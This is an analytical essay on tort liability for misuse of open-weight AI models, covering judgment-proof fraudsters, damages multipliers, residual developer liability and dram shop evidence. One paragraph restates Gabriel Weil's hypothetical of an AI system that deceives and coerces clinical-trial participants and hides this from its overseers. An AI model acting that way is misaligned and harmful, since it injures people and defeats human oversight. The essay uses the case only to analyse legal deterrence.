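The risk of bankruptcy can make a firm spend too much on avoiding accidents, as the economist T. R. Beard showed in 1990 (the top-right case in the table). Miceli and Segerson explain that if an accident bankrupts the firm, any dollar it spent on care would otherwise have gone to the victims. That dollar costs the firm something only if no accident happens, so the expected cost to the firm of a dollar of care is $1 minus the probability of an accident. The victims bear the rest by collecting less. Shavell knew that care could reduce the assets available for damages, but left this out of the model as an unimportant complication.

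In a made-up example, an accident would cost $100,000, and a firm can spend nothing, $10,000 or $20,000 on preventing it. The chance of an accident is 52%, 40% or 31%, respectively. These probabilities are high to make the effect easier to see. Spending $10,000 is best overall because it minimizes the total of spending on care and expected harm. The next table shows each firm's own expected cost, including its spending on care.

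| Firm | Spend nothing | Spend $10,000 | Spend $20,000 | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always liable, ample assets | $52,000 | $50,000 | $51,000 | $10,000 |
| Always liable, $100,000 in assets | $52,000 | $46,000 | $44,800 | $20,000 |
| Liable 75% of the time, ample assets | $39,000 | $40,000 | $43,250 | Nothing |
| Liable 75% of the time, $100,000 in assets | $39,000 | $37,000 | $38,600 | $10,000 |

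The firm that has $100,000 and is always held liable spends too much on care, because spending $20,000 leaves only $80,000 for victims to collect. The firm with ample assets and a 75% chance of being held liable spends too little. The firm with both problems spends the right amount, because its chance of escaping liability cancels out its incentive to overspend. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan conclude that adding a second failure of liability to the first can make society better off.

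But the conditions for this are narrow. In their analysis, a firm whose assets just cover the harm plus the right amount of care avoids taking too little care only if its chance of being held liable is at least 1/(1 + p), where p is the probability of an accident at the right level of care. This threshold is always more than one half. It is about 71% if p is 40%, and about 99% if p is 1%. Below the threshold, the firm takes too little care, although the two problems together can still be better than either alone. By comparison, police charge someone in well under 1% of online fraud cases.

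Overspending is also unusual when accidents are rare. Miceli and Segerson's equation for the firm's choice implies that a firm overspends only if its assets after paying for the right amount of care exceed (1 − p) times the harm, where p is the chance of an accident. The remaining assets must be more than 60% of the harm if that chance is 40%, and more than 99% if it is 1%. A much richer firm would pay for the accident and take the right amount of care, so for rare disasters the problem mostly affects firms whose assets are about as large as the harm. The models assume that people care only about the average cost, and Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan think that people who dislike risk might take too much care more often.

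Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest found a second reason for overspending on care, which applies even when care doesn't use up the assets available to pay damages. A shipowner can buy radar to make a wreck less likely and lifeboats to make one less deadly. An owner who would go bankrupt after a wreck saves money by leaving out the lifeboats. But a wreck would then cost the owner everything, so it may be worth buying more radar than would make sense on a ship with lifeboats. Even an owner who could have paid for the damage with both precautions in place may choose this combination.

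### Fraudsters, start-ups and large developers

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's examples include oil spills, toxic chemicals and air crashes. They did not write about AI, so applying their four cases to misusers and developers of open-weight models extends their work.

A deliberate fraudster who shows restraint mostly makes the harm smaller, by taking less from each victim or not exposing their data, and this usually uses up no collectable assets. The fraudster therefore falls in the all-or-nothing case at the bottom left. With $10,000 in assets and hundreds of thousands of dollars in losses, the model predicts no restraint. It may even overstate how much restraint fraudsters show in general, because it assumes that injurers get no benefit from the harm itself, and a fraudster who takes more from a victim usually earns more. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also leave out the decision whether to act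 at all, which is the most important one for a fraudster. Shavell's analysis covers that decision, and with the running example's numbers, the fraud goes ahead.

A careless start-up pays for testing and staff with the same money that would have to cover damages, so it belongs on the right-hand side of the table. If its assets are small compared with the harm, it will probably spend too little on preventing errors. If they are about the same size, it might spend too much. The shipowner's choice is a more realistic worry, because a start-up that expects one serious failure to bankrupt it has a reason to make its model more reliable, but little reason to pay for transfer limits or backups, or to begin with few customers.

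Suppose the law made a large developer, which is easy to find and has plenty of money, liable for misuse of its open-weight model. In cases of ordinary fraud, it would escape liability mainly because victims often can't show which model the fraudster used. If they could prove the link in 5% of cases, the developer would expect to pay for 5% of the harm. It would then take too little care, but it would still have some reason to reduce both the number of frauds and the size of the losses.

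The ceiling starts to matter when the total harm is enormous, whether from one catastrophe or many smaller claims. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets releases a model that someone could use to cause $500 billion in damage. Even if liability were certain, the developer would treat the damage as a $50 billion loss. Testing the model and filtering its training data make a catastrophe less likely and cost little compared with the developer's assets, so this is close to the top-left case. The developer would take some care, but only as much as if it could pay in full and had a 10% chance of being held liable.

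Insolvency could completely remove a developer's incentive to make a catastrophe smaller. The developer of an openly released model can't cut off users once an attack begins, so it must limit the damage mainly through decisions before release. A precaution that reduced the possible damage from $500 billion to $100 billion would prevent most of the harm, but it would save the developer nothing in damages because either amount would bankrupt it.

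## Can larger damages make up for rare detection?

If victims hold only one fraudster in a hundred liable, a court could make that one pay a hundred times the harm. Fraudsters would then expect to pay, on average, for all the harm they cause. This works only if the defendant can afford the damages.

### Where the multiplier comes from

Suppose a court sets damages at m times the harm h, where m is the damages multiplier. A misuser who has ample assets and a probability a of being held liable expects to pay a × m × h. This equals the harm when m = 1/a, so if the chance of liability is one in four, damages need to be four times the harm.

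Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, traces the idea that larger penalties can make up for rare detection to Cesare Beccaria in 1766, and credits much of its modern influence to the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) treats crime as a choice people make when it offers them more than other uses of their time and money. If conviction were certain, the right fine would equal the harm plus the cost of catching the offender. Because offenders may escape, the fine should be higher, and Becker sees this as the justification for triple damages in American antitrust cases.

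*Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) applies the same reasoning to the sums that American courts sometimes award on top of compensation. It argues that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. In an example from *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a firm that dumps toxic waste at night should pay more than the harm it causes, unlike a firm that causes harm in plain view. By that test, a company whose AI system loses its customers' money should usually pay ordinary damages, while someone who runs a face-swapping tool under a false name should pay a multiple of the harm.

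Larger fines also seem to cost society less than catching more offenders, which takes police and courts. A larger fine mostly moves more money from the offender to someone else. Becker shows that if offenders cared only about the average penalty, society would do best to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. That would help with open-weight models, whose misusers are hard to catch.

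### Who could pay a hundred times the harm?

The fraudster in the running example has a 1% chance of being held liable for $200,000 of harm, so a multiplier of 100 would raise the award to $20 million. A fraudster with $200,000 could pay ordinary damages in full but would be $19.8 million short of the multiplied award.

With a multiplier, the formula for the expected payment becomes a × min(mh, t), and t caps it as before.

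| Fraudster's collectable assets | Expected payment, m = 1 | m = 25 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| $200,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $5 million | $2,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $20 million | $2,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |

The multiplier works fully only if the defendant's assets are at least h/a, the harm divided by the probability of detection. Rare detection therefore makes some people judgment-proof who could have paid damages equal to the harm. A smaller multiplier of 25 would cancel the fraudster's $50,000 gain, but the award would still be $5 million.

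At actual detection rates, awards would have to be even larger. Police in England and Wales charge someone in about one of every 222 recorded frauds. If that were also the chance of having to pay damages, the award against whoever impersonated Steve Burton and took $81,304 would have to be about $18 million.

### When the defendant might go bankrupt

Larger damages can still help if some accidents would bankrupt the defendant and others wouldn't. In *Noncompensatory Damages and Potential Insolvency*, Boyd and Ingberman (1994) study damages set above or below the harm in cases where the defendant may be unable to pay.

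Suppose the payments firm has $120,000 in assets and is always held liable. Its owner could do the $10,000 check, which cuts the chance of an error from 20% to 5%. Nine in ten errors cost customers $30,000 each, and the rest cost $1 million each. The average error costs $127,000, so the check would prevent about $19,000 of expected harm a year. Under ordinary damages, the firm would pay $30,000 for a small error and lose its $120,000 in a large one, an average of $39,000. The check would reduce the firm's expected losses by only $5,850 a year, which is less than the check costs, so the owner wouldn't do it.

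If the court tripled the damages, a small error would cost the firm $90,000, and a large one would still cost $120,000, the most the firm can pay. The average cost of an error would rise to $93,000, and the check would save the firm $13,950, enough to make it worthwhile. Overcharging for small errors makes up for what the firm can't pay after a large one. If every error caused $1 million in harm, tripling the damages would change nothing, because the firm already couldn't pay the full amount.

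Larger awards can also backfire when care makes accidents smaller. The firm with $160,000 in the earlier example bought a limit on transfers because its expected bill was $15,000 with the limit and $16,000 without. If damages doubled, the firm would drop the limit, because its expected bill would rise to $20,000 with the limit but stay at $16,000 without it, since the firm can't lose more than it has.

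### Prison and bans

When offenders can't pay, economists usually recommend another form of punishment. Becker prefers fines wherever offenders can pay, because prison uses up guards, buildings and the prisoner's own time. But fines alone aren't enough when the harm exceeds the offender's resources, and Becker thinks this explains why prison and probation are the main punishments for serious crimes.

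The less likely conviction is, the longer a sentence must be to deter fraud. Suppose the fraudster would pay $100,000 to avoid a year in prison. If conviction were certain, a sentence of just over six months would outweigh the $50,000 gain. At a 10% chance of conviction, the sentence would have to exceed five years, and at 1%, fifty years. Becker adds that people lose less from a given sentence if they could earn little outside prison. The threat of prison may therefore do almost nothing to deter a trafficked worker in a scam compound.

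Even when it doesn't deter people, prison keeps offenders from committing most crimes while they are inside. This could matter a good deal for someone who would otherwise defraud hundreds of people, if the police find that person first.

Courts can also ban people from an activity. A ban on running nudify sites, like the one Briver accepted, is fairly easy to police because a website that sells to the public has to be visible to its customers. But a person banned from using an open-weight model can keep running a copy on a laptop, and nobody is likely to notice.

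### Certainty against severity

Raising the penalty exactly offsets a low chance of punishment only if offenders care about the average penalty alone. A certain penalty of $200,000 and a 1% chance of losing $20 million have the same average, but people who like risk will prefer the second. Becker shows that such people respond more to a rise in the chance of conviction than to an equal percentage rise in the penalty. The multiplier m = 1/a is therefore too small for them and too large for people who dislike risk.

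The evidence Becker cites suggests that offenders prefer risk. Two studies from the 1960s compared seven serious crimes, including robbery, burglary and car theft, across American states. Crime was lower where conviction was more likely and where punishment was harsher, and the likelihood of conviction usually had the larger effect. Becker also quotes a judge, Lord Shawness, who thought certainty of detection "far more important than severity of punishment".

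These studies are weak evidence about online fraud because they concern crimes that mostly happen in person. Comparisons between states can also mislead, since a crime wave may overwhelm the police and lower the conviction rate. Still, the findings are consistent with misusers hardly thinking about being caught. Craswell notes that deterrence depends on how likely defendants think they are to be caught. Someone convinced that a model on a home computer leaves no trace puts that probability at zero, so multiplying the damages by 100 leaves that person's expected payment at zero.

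### Multiplying the developer's damages

A large developer is a much better candidate for multiplied damages than a fraudster, assuming the law makes it liable for misuse. Suppose people use its open-weight model for 500 frauds a year, each costing victims $200,000, and victims can trace 5% of the frauds to the model. With ordinary damages, the developer pays in 25 cases, for a total of $5 million against $100 million of harm. With a multiplier of m = 20, it pays $4 million in each of those cases, or the full $100 million.

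This changes which precautions are worth buying. If $10 million of extra testing and safeguards would prevent a fifth of the frauds, victims would benefit by $20 million a year. The developer would save only $1 million in damages under the ordinary rule, but the full $20 million with the multiplier. Its liability is also more predictable than a single fraudster's, because it is spread over many cases.

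However, the court has to know that victims trace 5% of cases. It can count the 25 cases they traced, but not the other 475. If it thinks victims trace 10% of cases, it will set m at 10 and the developer will pay for half the harm. If it thinks they trace 2.5%, the developer will pay for twice the harm. Even for fraud as a whole, the survey estimate for England and Wales is more than three times the recorded number, and a court would need an estimate for a single model.

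A developer's own behaviour can also change its chance of being held liable. Craswell gives the example of a firm with a 1% risk of a toxic leak. The leak would cause $6 million in damage, or $5 million if the firm altered its operations, so the alteration would reduce expected harm by $10,000. If the firm has a 25% chance of being held liable either way, the alteration saves it only $2,500 in expected damages, and a multiplier of four corrects this. But regulators may be more lenient with a firm that is visibly taking precautions. If altering its operations also cut the chance of liability to 10%, the firm would save $10,000 under ordinary damages, and a fixed multiplier of four would raise the saving to $40,000, far more than the reduction in expected harm.

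A court could avoid this by recalculating the multiplier for each defendant. The firm that made no changes would pay four times $6 million, or $24 million, and the more careful firm would pay ten times $5 million, or $50 million. This would give firms the right incentives, but a judge would have trouble explaining to the careful firm why it owes more than twice as much for a smaller leak.

Developers of open models could face the opposite problem, because some good behaviour makes liability more likely. Suppose a developer added a watermark that most fraudsters didn't bother to remove, and the share of traceable frauds rose from 5% to 10%. If the multiplier m stayed at 20, the developer's annual bill would double to $200 million, even though the model did no more harm. The developer would do better to leave the watermark out unless courts lowered m to 10.

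Multiplied damages would also bring more victims to court. The average victim of the Taipei romance fraud lost $1,400. Damages of twenty times that would be $28,000, and a lawyer might take that case. More lawsuits would raise the chance of liability, so the multiplier would have to fall as more victims sued. Paying the extra money to the state instead of the victim would weaken this effect but would leave more small losses unpursued.

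### Charging for catastrophes that didn't happen

A developer with $50 billion can't pay for $500 billion of damage, whatever multiplier a court applies. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that courts charge for such risks earlier, when an AI system causes a "near miss", a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. His reasoning resembles the case for tripling the payments firm's damages, in that the defendant pays extra for accidents it can afford because it couldn't pay for the largest ones.

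Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. A court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Punitive damages would divide that $2 billion among the participants, so each would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

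The $2 billion covers the whole risk only if an accident like this was certain to happen and end in a judgment. If only one in ten such deployments led to a near miss, developers would expect to pay $200 million per deployment, and the award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference. In Filan's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil describes spreading the charge for the unrealised risk across the cases that courts can compensate. He also says that current insurance policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion. Harms above the insurable level would count towards punitive damages, and a developer could raise that level by showing that it could buy more cover.

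Weil proposes larger punitive damages for an accident if the precautions that prevent it also tend to prevent a catastrophe. Much of the misuse of open-weight models gives little information about catastrophic risk. A romance fraud with a cloned face doesn't show whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon, and safeguards against the fraud wouldn't prevent the weapon. A failed poisoning by someone who had followed the model's instructions would be a much stronger case for these damages. Even then, neither the award nor a safer next release would change the copies already in circulation.

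### What American law allows

Courts can't simply adopt these formulas, because current US law generally requires plaintiffs seeking punitive damages to show that the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Weil expects that few plaintiffs harmed by AI could show this. A developer that tested its model carefully and released it in good faith would normally owe compensation at most, even if victims could trace only a few of the harms back to it.

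Many economists of law think this requirement is a mistake. Calandrillo (2012) argues that courts should award punitive damages even for conduct that isn't outrageous if the defendant has escaped liability before, and that huge awards for merely offensive conduct can deter too much. Weil believes that state courts and state or federal legislatures have the power to drop the requirement.

The constitutional limits are harder to change. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a couple won $145 million in punitive damages from their car insurer, which had refused in bad faith to settle a claim against them. The US Supreme Court struck down the award because the couple had already received $1 million in full compensation (Sharkey 2003). The Court indicated that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process.

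| Case | Multiplier needed | Punitive damages per $1 of compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, 10% of harms traced | 10 | $9 |
| Developer, 5% of harms traced | 20 | $19 |
| Fraudster with a 1% chance of liability | 100 | $99 |
| Weil's clinical trial | 201 | $200 |

If punitive damages are limited to nine times compensatory damages, the total award can reach ten times the harm, which fully corrects for escape only if the chance of liability is at least 10%. If victims could identify a developer's model in only 5% of cases, the developer would pay for half the harm. Weil points out that some precedents support higher ratios. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people who aren't part of the lawsuit, and the multiplier is meant to make the defendant pay for those people's losses.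 Legislatures have sometimes written a multiple into a statute, as Congress did with triple damages in antitrust law, but triple damages are enough only if victims win at least a third of the time.

A foreign developer may also have few assets that an American court can reach. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. Without such a treaty, a multiplied award against the Chinese developer of a popular open model might be no easier to collect than an ordinary award.

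### Juries, guesses and missing warnings

In Weil's clinical trial case, the punitive damages would be $2 billion if the jury put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, but $200 million if it put the risk at 0.02%. Experts disagree about such risks by at least a factor of ten. Weil answers that regulators have to make the same guess, at least implicitly, before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury would know how the system had failed. He also tells Filan that juries needn't be accurate in each case, as long as they don't systematically err too high or too low, because developers respond to the award they expect.

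That defence is weaker when awards approach the developer's total assets, because high guesses no longer fully cancel out low ones. Suppose the right award is $40 billion and juries are equally likely to choose $10 billion or $70 billion. They are correct on average, but a developer with only $50 billion can't pay the higher award in full, so its expected payment is $30 billion.

Weil accepts that the proposal fails if catastrophes come without near misses. A developer that is confident it will never face a near-miss lawsuit has little reason to worry about punitive damages, and it couldn't pay for the catastrophe either. He also concedes that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents might do little to prevent large ones, though he sees no strong reason to expect either problem.

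His main example is an AI system that misbehaves on its own, and some early failures seem likely in that case. People who plan an attack with an open-weight model are a harder case because they have every reason to hide their failures. If a group's first three attempts to make a pathogen fail in a private laboratory, no one is injured or files a lawsuit, and the developer never learns that its model was involved.

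## Should developers pay what misusers cannot?

Under residual developer liability, the misuser pays damages first and the developer pays whatever the misuser cannot. This would give the developer a reason to prevent misuse, and victims would get their money, because a company that trains large AI models usually has a known address and far more money than a scammer. In the running example, a fraudster with $10,000 causes $200,000 of harm, so the developer would owe $190,000. If nobody finds the fraudster, the developer would owe the full $200,000, provided the victims can show which model the fraudster used.

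California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont have sought to codify or expand developers' liability when other people misuse or modify their most advanced models, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, which opposes such rules. Many of these measures exempt models that are cheap to train. A face-swapping program that runs on a gaming laptop might well be exempt, even though scammers use programs like it every day.

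### How the rule works when users are alike

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, ask when the maker of a dangerous product should pay for harm its customers cause other people. In their model, many competing manufacturers each decide how much to spend on safety. Buyers can see how safe a product is before they choose it, and then decide how much to buy and how carefully to use it. Manufacturers can always pay damages, but buyers may be unable to.

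Suppose each unit has a probability p of causing harm h to an outsider, and the buyer has assets t. Under residual liability, the buyer owes the smaller of h and t, and the manufacturer owes the rest. Competition pushes the price down to the manufacturer's costs, which now include the damages it expects to pay:

price = production cost + safety spending + p × (h − min(h, t))

The buyer pays this price, spends something on care, and expects to pay p × min(h, t) in damages. The total is the cost of production, safety and care plus p × h, which is the full cost to society of using the product.

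In a made-up example, competing companies sell an AI bookkeeping program to small firms that each have $20,000 in assets. A copy costs $1,000 to supply and has a 20% chance of losing $100,000 of an outsider's money. A firm can review the program's work for $2,000, which lowers that chance by 12 percentage points. The maker can add a safety feature for $4,000, which lowers the chance by 6 points.

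| Who is liable | Does the firm review? | Does the maker add the feature? | Chance of a loss | Price | Firm's total cost | Total cost including outsiders' losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm alone | Yes | No | 8% | $1,000 | $4,600 | $11,000 |
| The maker alone | No | Yes | 14% | $19,000 | $19,000 | $19,000 |
| The firm first, the maker for the rest | Yes | Yes | 2% | $6,600 | $9,000 | $9,000 |

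If only the firm is liable, it reviews the work because doing so saves it $2,400 in expected damages, but it will not pay a maker $4,000 for the safety feature, which would save it only $1,200. If only the maker is liable, it adds the feature, but the firm has no reason to review the work. Residual liability gets the firm to review the work and the maker to add the feature.

Residual liability also corrects the number of copies sold. When users alone are liable, a firm that values the program at $7,000 would buy it because its own cost is only $4,600, even though the total cost is $11,000. Under residual liability, the firm would face the full $9,000 and would not buy it.

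Hay and Spier prove that residual liability is the best strict liability rule when buyers are alike and too poor to pay in full. Buyers still take too little care under this rule. A second review that cost $500 and cut the chance of a loss by one more percentage point would save outsiders $1,000 but the firm only $200. The maker would save the other $800, but Hay and Spier assume that makers can't control how customers use the product after the sale. If the firms had $100,000 each, maker liability would be unnecessary, because they would review the work and insist on the feature themselves.

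Hay and Spier add in a footnote that similar results would hold for buyers who have plenty of money but are unlikely to have to pay. Suppose the bookkeeping firms could pay in full, but victims trace only 1% of losses to them. A firm would then expect to pay $1,000 per loss, so the $2,000 review would save it only $120, and no firm would do it. The makers would add the feature and pay for 99% of the losses, and the price would be $18,860. If users almost always escape liability, residual liability therefore works nearly the same way as liability for the maker alone, improving the design and the price but doing little to make users more careful.

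The footnote also assumes that a victim who can't identify the user can identify the model's developer, but someone who runs an open-weight model at home may leave no trace of who they are or whose model they used.

### When harmless users pay for harmful ones

The argument for residual liability weakens when some users are much more dangerous than others. Hay and Spier give an example in which a product costs $10 to make. Of every 100 people, 99 value the product at $12.99 and harm nobody. The other one values the product at $310.01 and causes $300 of harm. None of them can pay damages.

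If makers aren't liable, the price is $10 and everyone buys. The harmless buyers gain $2.99 each, or $296.01 in total. The harmful buyer gets $310.01 of value from a purchase that costs society $310, so that sale also produces a net gain of one cent.

Under residual liability, makers spread the $300 over all 100 buyers because they can't tell them apart, and charge each $13. That is one cent more than the harmless buyers will pay, so they leave. The makers must then recover the whole $300 from the one remaining buyer, who still buys when the price rises to $310. Society loses $296.01 of benefits, and the harm does not fall.

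The result depends partly on what the harmful buyer gains. Suppose this buyer is a fraudster who would make $50 from the product. At $310 the fraudster won't buy either, so the market closes. Closing it prevents $300 of harm, but society is still $36.01 worse off than when everyone could buy at $10. If the fraudster's $50 isn't counted as a benefit, society is $13.99 better off without the product. Hay and Spier call the proper treatment of criminals' gains debatable and don't try to settle it.

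Liability raises a product's price by the average harm per buyer, but the price should rise by the average harm done by the buyers whom a slightly higher price would drive away. Suppose 100 of a product's 1,000 buyers cause $50 of harm each, an average of $5 per buyer. If a small price rise would drive away ten buyers, five of them harmful, the price should include $25 for harm. If all ten are harmless, it should include nothing.

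Residual liability is therefore better than liability for users alone when harmful users are more sensitive to price than harmless users. When they are less sensitive, either rule may be better, and the case for residual liability weakens as fewer users cause the same total harm.

Prices probably deter some people who misuse AI more than others. A $50 charge wouldn't stop a fraudster who expects to make $50,000, and it might stop a student who wants to experiment with a model. But it might also stop a 14-year-old who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate.

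Hay and Spier suggest a damages multiplier below one when harmful users care less about price than other users do, whereas rare detection calls for a multiplier above one. In their example, making manufacturers pay 99% of the harm would lower the price to $12.97 and keep both kinds of buyer in the market. But a court would need to know what each kind is willing to pay, and lower damages would give manufacturers less reason to design safer products.

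Differences in wealth cause another distortion. Makers expect to pay for accidents caused by buyers without assets, so they want to charge those buyers more, which gives the buyers a reason to pretend to be solvent. In the model, makers respond by also selling an excessively safe version. Solvent buyers choose it because they would have to pay for an accident themselves, while buyers with nothing to lose won't pay extra for safety. This separates the two groups, but makers spend too much on safety for solvent buyers. Residual liability is worth this waste only if enough buyers are insolvent.

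### What changes when copies are free

Hay and Spier did not analyse products that anyone can copy for free, so extending their model to open-weight releases is an inference. The main difference is that developers can't build the expected harm into the price users pay. If a developer charged $3 a copy to cover misuse, one person could pay and post the weights for everyone else. The developer also can't charge a likely fraudster more than a hospital, or turn the fraudster away. Liability can therefore influence only the model's design and the decision to release it.

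Liability affects design here much as it does for the bookkeeping program. A liable developer gains from any safeguard that costs less than the damages it avoids. Without liability, a developer gains little from making a free model harder to misuse, because few people choose a model on the grounds that strangers would find it hard to abuse, though honest businesses may prefer one that makes fewer mistakes with their customers' money.

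The release decision is all or nothing, so harmless users can't leave one by one as the price rises, and the spiral from $13 to $310 can't happen. The developer compares its gain from releasing the model with the damages it expects to pay. Take the developer from the earlier example, whose model people use to commit 500 frauds a year, costing victims $100 million. Suppose the release earns it $30 million a year, mainly by attracting customers to its paid services. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would keep the weights to itself, even if the public gained far more than $100 million from them. If victims could trace only 5% of the frauds to the model, it would expect to pay $5 million and would release the weights. It would withhold them if victims could trace more than 30%.

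Better tracing would therefore give the developer more reason to add safeguards, but also more reason not to release the model at all. A company that sells its product can raise the price and sell somewhat fewer copies rather than withhold it, but an open-weight developer can't choose the number of copies.

Under residual liability, a developer can owe more than the marginal harm of its release. If 400 of the 500 fraudsters would otherwise have used a rival's model, the release adds only 100 frauds, or $20 million of harm, but the developer would be liable for all $100 million. It might withhold a useful model to avoid that bill, and 400 of the frauds would happen anyway. Applying the rule to every developer would leave misusers with fewer new alternatives, but they could still use models already in circulation and any from developers abroad whom courts can't reach.

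A developer could try to recover the damages from customers of its paid products. If it had a million subscribers to a hosted version, recovering $100 million in a year would add $100 to each subscriber's annual bill. Those subscribers would be paying for harm that other people do with free copies, and a competitor that published no weights could undercut the developer by $100. The developer could keep its subscribers by ending its open releases.

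A tax might avoid the expense of lawsuits. Hay and Spier consider a tax set at the marginal harm from one more sale, but nobody counts the copies of an openly released model, so no government could collect it. A flat tax on each release would be easier to collect, but it would discourage releases without giving developers a reason to make their models safer.

### A developer without competitors

Hay and Spier's model relies heavily on competition, which makes manufacturers pass their costs and savings on to buyers. Friehe, Rössler and Schulte (2023), in *Probing the case for manufacturer liability for harms caused by judgment-proof consumers*, replace the competing manufacturers with a monopolist. They find that residual liability still does at least as well as liability for users alone if the monopolist can tell its customers apart. If it can't, the same is true when customers differ only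 in their wealth, but either rule may be better when they differ in how much harm they cause.

A monopolist that sells a single version to everyone has to set a price that its least willing customer will accept. In this model, that customer is the one who expects to pay the most in damages, so the monopolist chooses its safety spending to suit that customer. Under residual liability, it also considers the harm that it would have to pay for.

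Suppose the harm from an accident varies evenly across customers from zero to $100,000, and they all have the same assets. The right amount of safety is the amount chosen when each accident is counted as the average harm, $50,000. The table shows the figure that the monopolist in effect uses, calculated with the formulas of Friehe and colleagues.

| Each customer's assets | Users alone liable | Residual liability |
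|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | $52,000 |
| $60,000 | $60,000 | $68,000 |

When customers have $20,000, the monopolist spends close to the right amount under residual liability and much too little without it. When they have $60,000, it spends too much with or without residual liability, but more so with it. A liable monopolist may also stop serving customers who can't pay damages. That is desirable if those customers do more harm than good, but not if most of them are honest people with little money.

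These findings apply better to a dominant company that sells access to a hosted model than to one that publishes weights, since a developer that gives its model away has no price to set. But such a developer still has the monopolist's problem of offering one product to people who cause very different amounts of harm.

### Several suppliers to one crime

Hay and Spier assume a single manufacturer and leave open where corporate responsibility should end. In 1995 Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people when he blew up a federal building in Oklahoma City with a mixture of fertiliser and diesel fuel loaded into a rented truck. Should the fertiliser's maker, the fuel company and the truck rental firm all have paid? Victims sued the fertiliser's maker, but a federal appeals court rejected their claim in 1998.

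A deepfake romance fraud can have many suppliers, including the developer of the base model, the volunteer who removed its safeguards, and the messaging service the scammer used to reach the victim.

Suppose a fraud is expected to cause $20,000 in harm, and any one of three suppliers could prevent it for $9,000. If they split the damages equally, each expects to pay about $6,667, which is less than the cost of prevention, so none of them acts. If each must separately pay for the full harm, each has a reason to act when the others don't. But if nobody prevents the fraud, they can expect to pay $60,000 in total, three times the harm, and some may stop supplying honest customers. A court could make one supplier pay all the damages, which works if that supplier can prevent the fraud cheaply.

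*Responsibility follows control* implies that the court should choose the defendant who controlled the decision that led to the harm. If the bookkeeping program sends money to a stranger, the company that let it make payments without a person's approval seems a better defendant than the developer of the underlying model. In a romance fraud, an anonymous volunteer who removed the model's safeguards may have made the most important choice. Residual liability would then make the developer pay the volunteer's share as well as the fraudster's.

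Courts already deal with this problem in drunk-driving cases. After a drunk driver killed a bride on her wedding night in Folly Beach, South Carolina, her husband sued more than ten bars and restaurants, according to Carolina News and Reporter.

### Bars that serve drunk drivers

If a bar illegally serves an underage or already drunk customer who then hurts someone, most American states let the victim sue the bar. Lawyers call this dram shop liability. *Dram Shop Liability* (2021), a summary from a federal committee on underage drinking, reports that in 2020, 45 states imposed it for serving underage customers. The young drinker is the main defendant, and victims typically sue the bar when the drinker can't pay in full. Dram shop liability therefore closely resembles residual liability, though the bar usually must have been at least careless.

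*Effects of Dram Shop Liability and Enhanced Overservice Law Enforcement Initiatives* (Rammohan, Hahn and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 11 studies of whether bar liability reduces harm. Ten compared American states over time, using statistical models to separate the effect of this liability from that of other policies.

| Outcome | Studies | Difference where bars were liable |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol-related road deaths | 6 | 3.7% to 11.3% lower, with a median of 6.4% |
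| All road deaths | 2 | Median of 4.8% lower |
| Road deaths involving underage drinkers | 4 | 2.2% to 13.0% lower |
| Binge drinking | 2 | 1.2% and 2.4% lower, not statistically significant |

The remaining study examined two lawsuits that families of people killed in drunk-driving crashes filed against bars in Texas in 1983 and 1984. Newspapers and the alcohol trade press covered both cases. The researchers tracked single-vehicle crashes at night, which often involve alcohol, and compared Texas with the 47 other mainland states. These crashes fell by 6.6% after the first suit and by another 5.3% after the second. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first suit's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 11.3%. Still, the declines suggest that bar owners responded to the news that they could be sued.

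The state comparisons all point the same way, but they cover overlapping states and years, so they are not fully independent. Much of the research also predates the late 1990s, when states began to cap damages and demand stronger proof. Medical Xpress' *Fewer states holding alcohol retailers responsible for harms from illegal service* (2013) reports that this liability gradually eroded between 1989 and 2011, so the effect today may be smaller.

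Other policies may work better than liability. Chaloupka, Saffer and Grossman (1993), in *Alcohol Control Policies and Motor Vehicle Fatalities*, found that beer taxes and one-year licence suspensions did the most to reduce road deaths. Bar liability, a minimum drinking age of 21 and roadside breath tests were the next most effective. A beer tax works by raising the price, so the same approach would not work for a free model. Licence suspensions act on drivers, whom police can stop at the roadside.

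Rammohan and colleagues found no study of what bar liability costs, but it can be expensive, as it was in South Carolina. Until 2026, a bar there could owe all the damages in an alcohol case even if others were also at fault, according to States Newsroom's *SC governor celebrates new law aimed at reducing insurance costs* (2025). Insurers lost about $1.77 for every dollar of premium they earned on bars' liability cover between 2017 and 2022, according to the South Carolina Department of Insurance's *Status Report on the South Carolina Commercial Liability Insurance Market* (2024). The same insurers appear to have made money on this cover in neighbouring states. State law also required bars to carry at least $1 million of cover, and several bars and music venues closed because they couldn't afford it.

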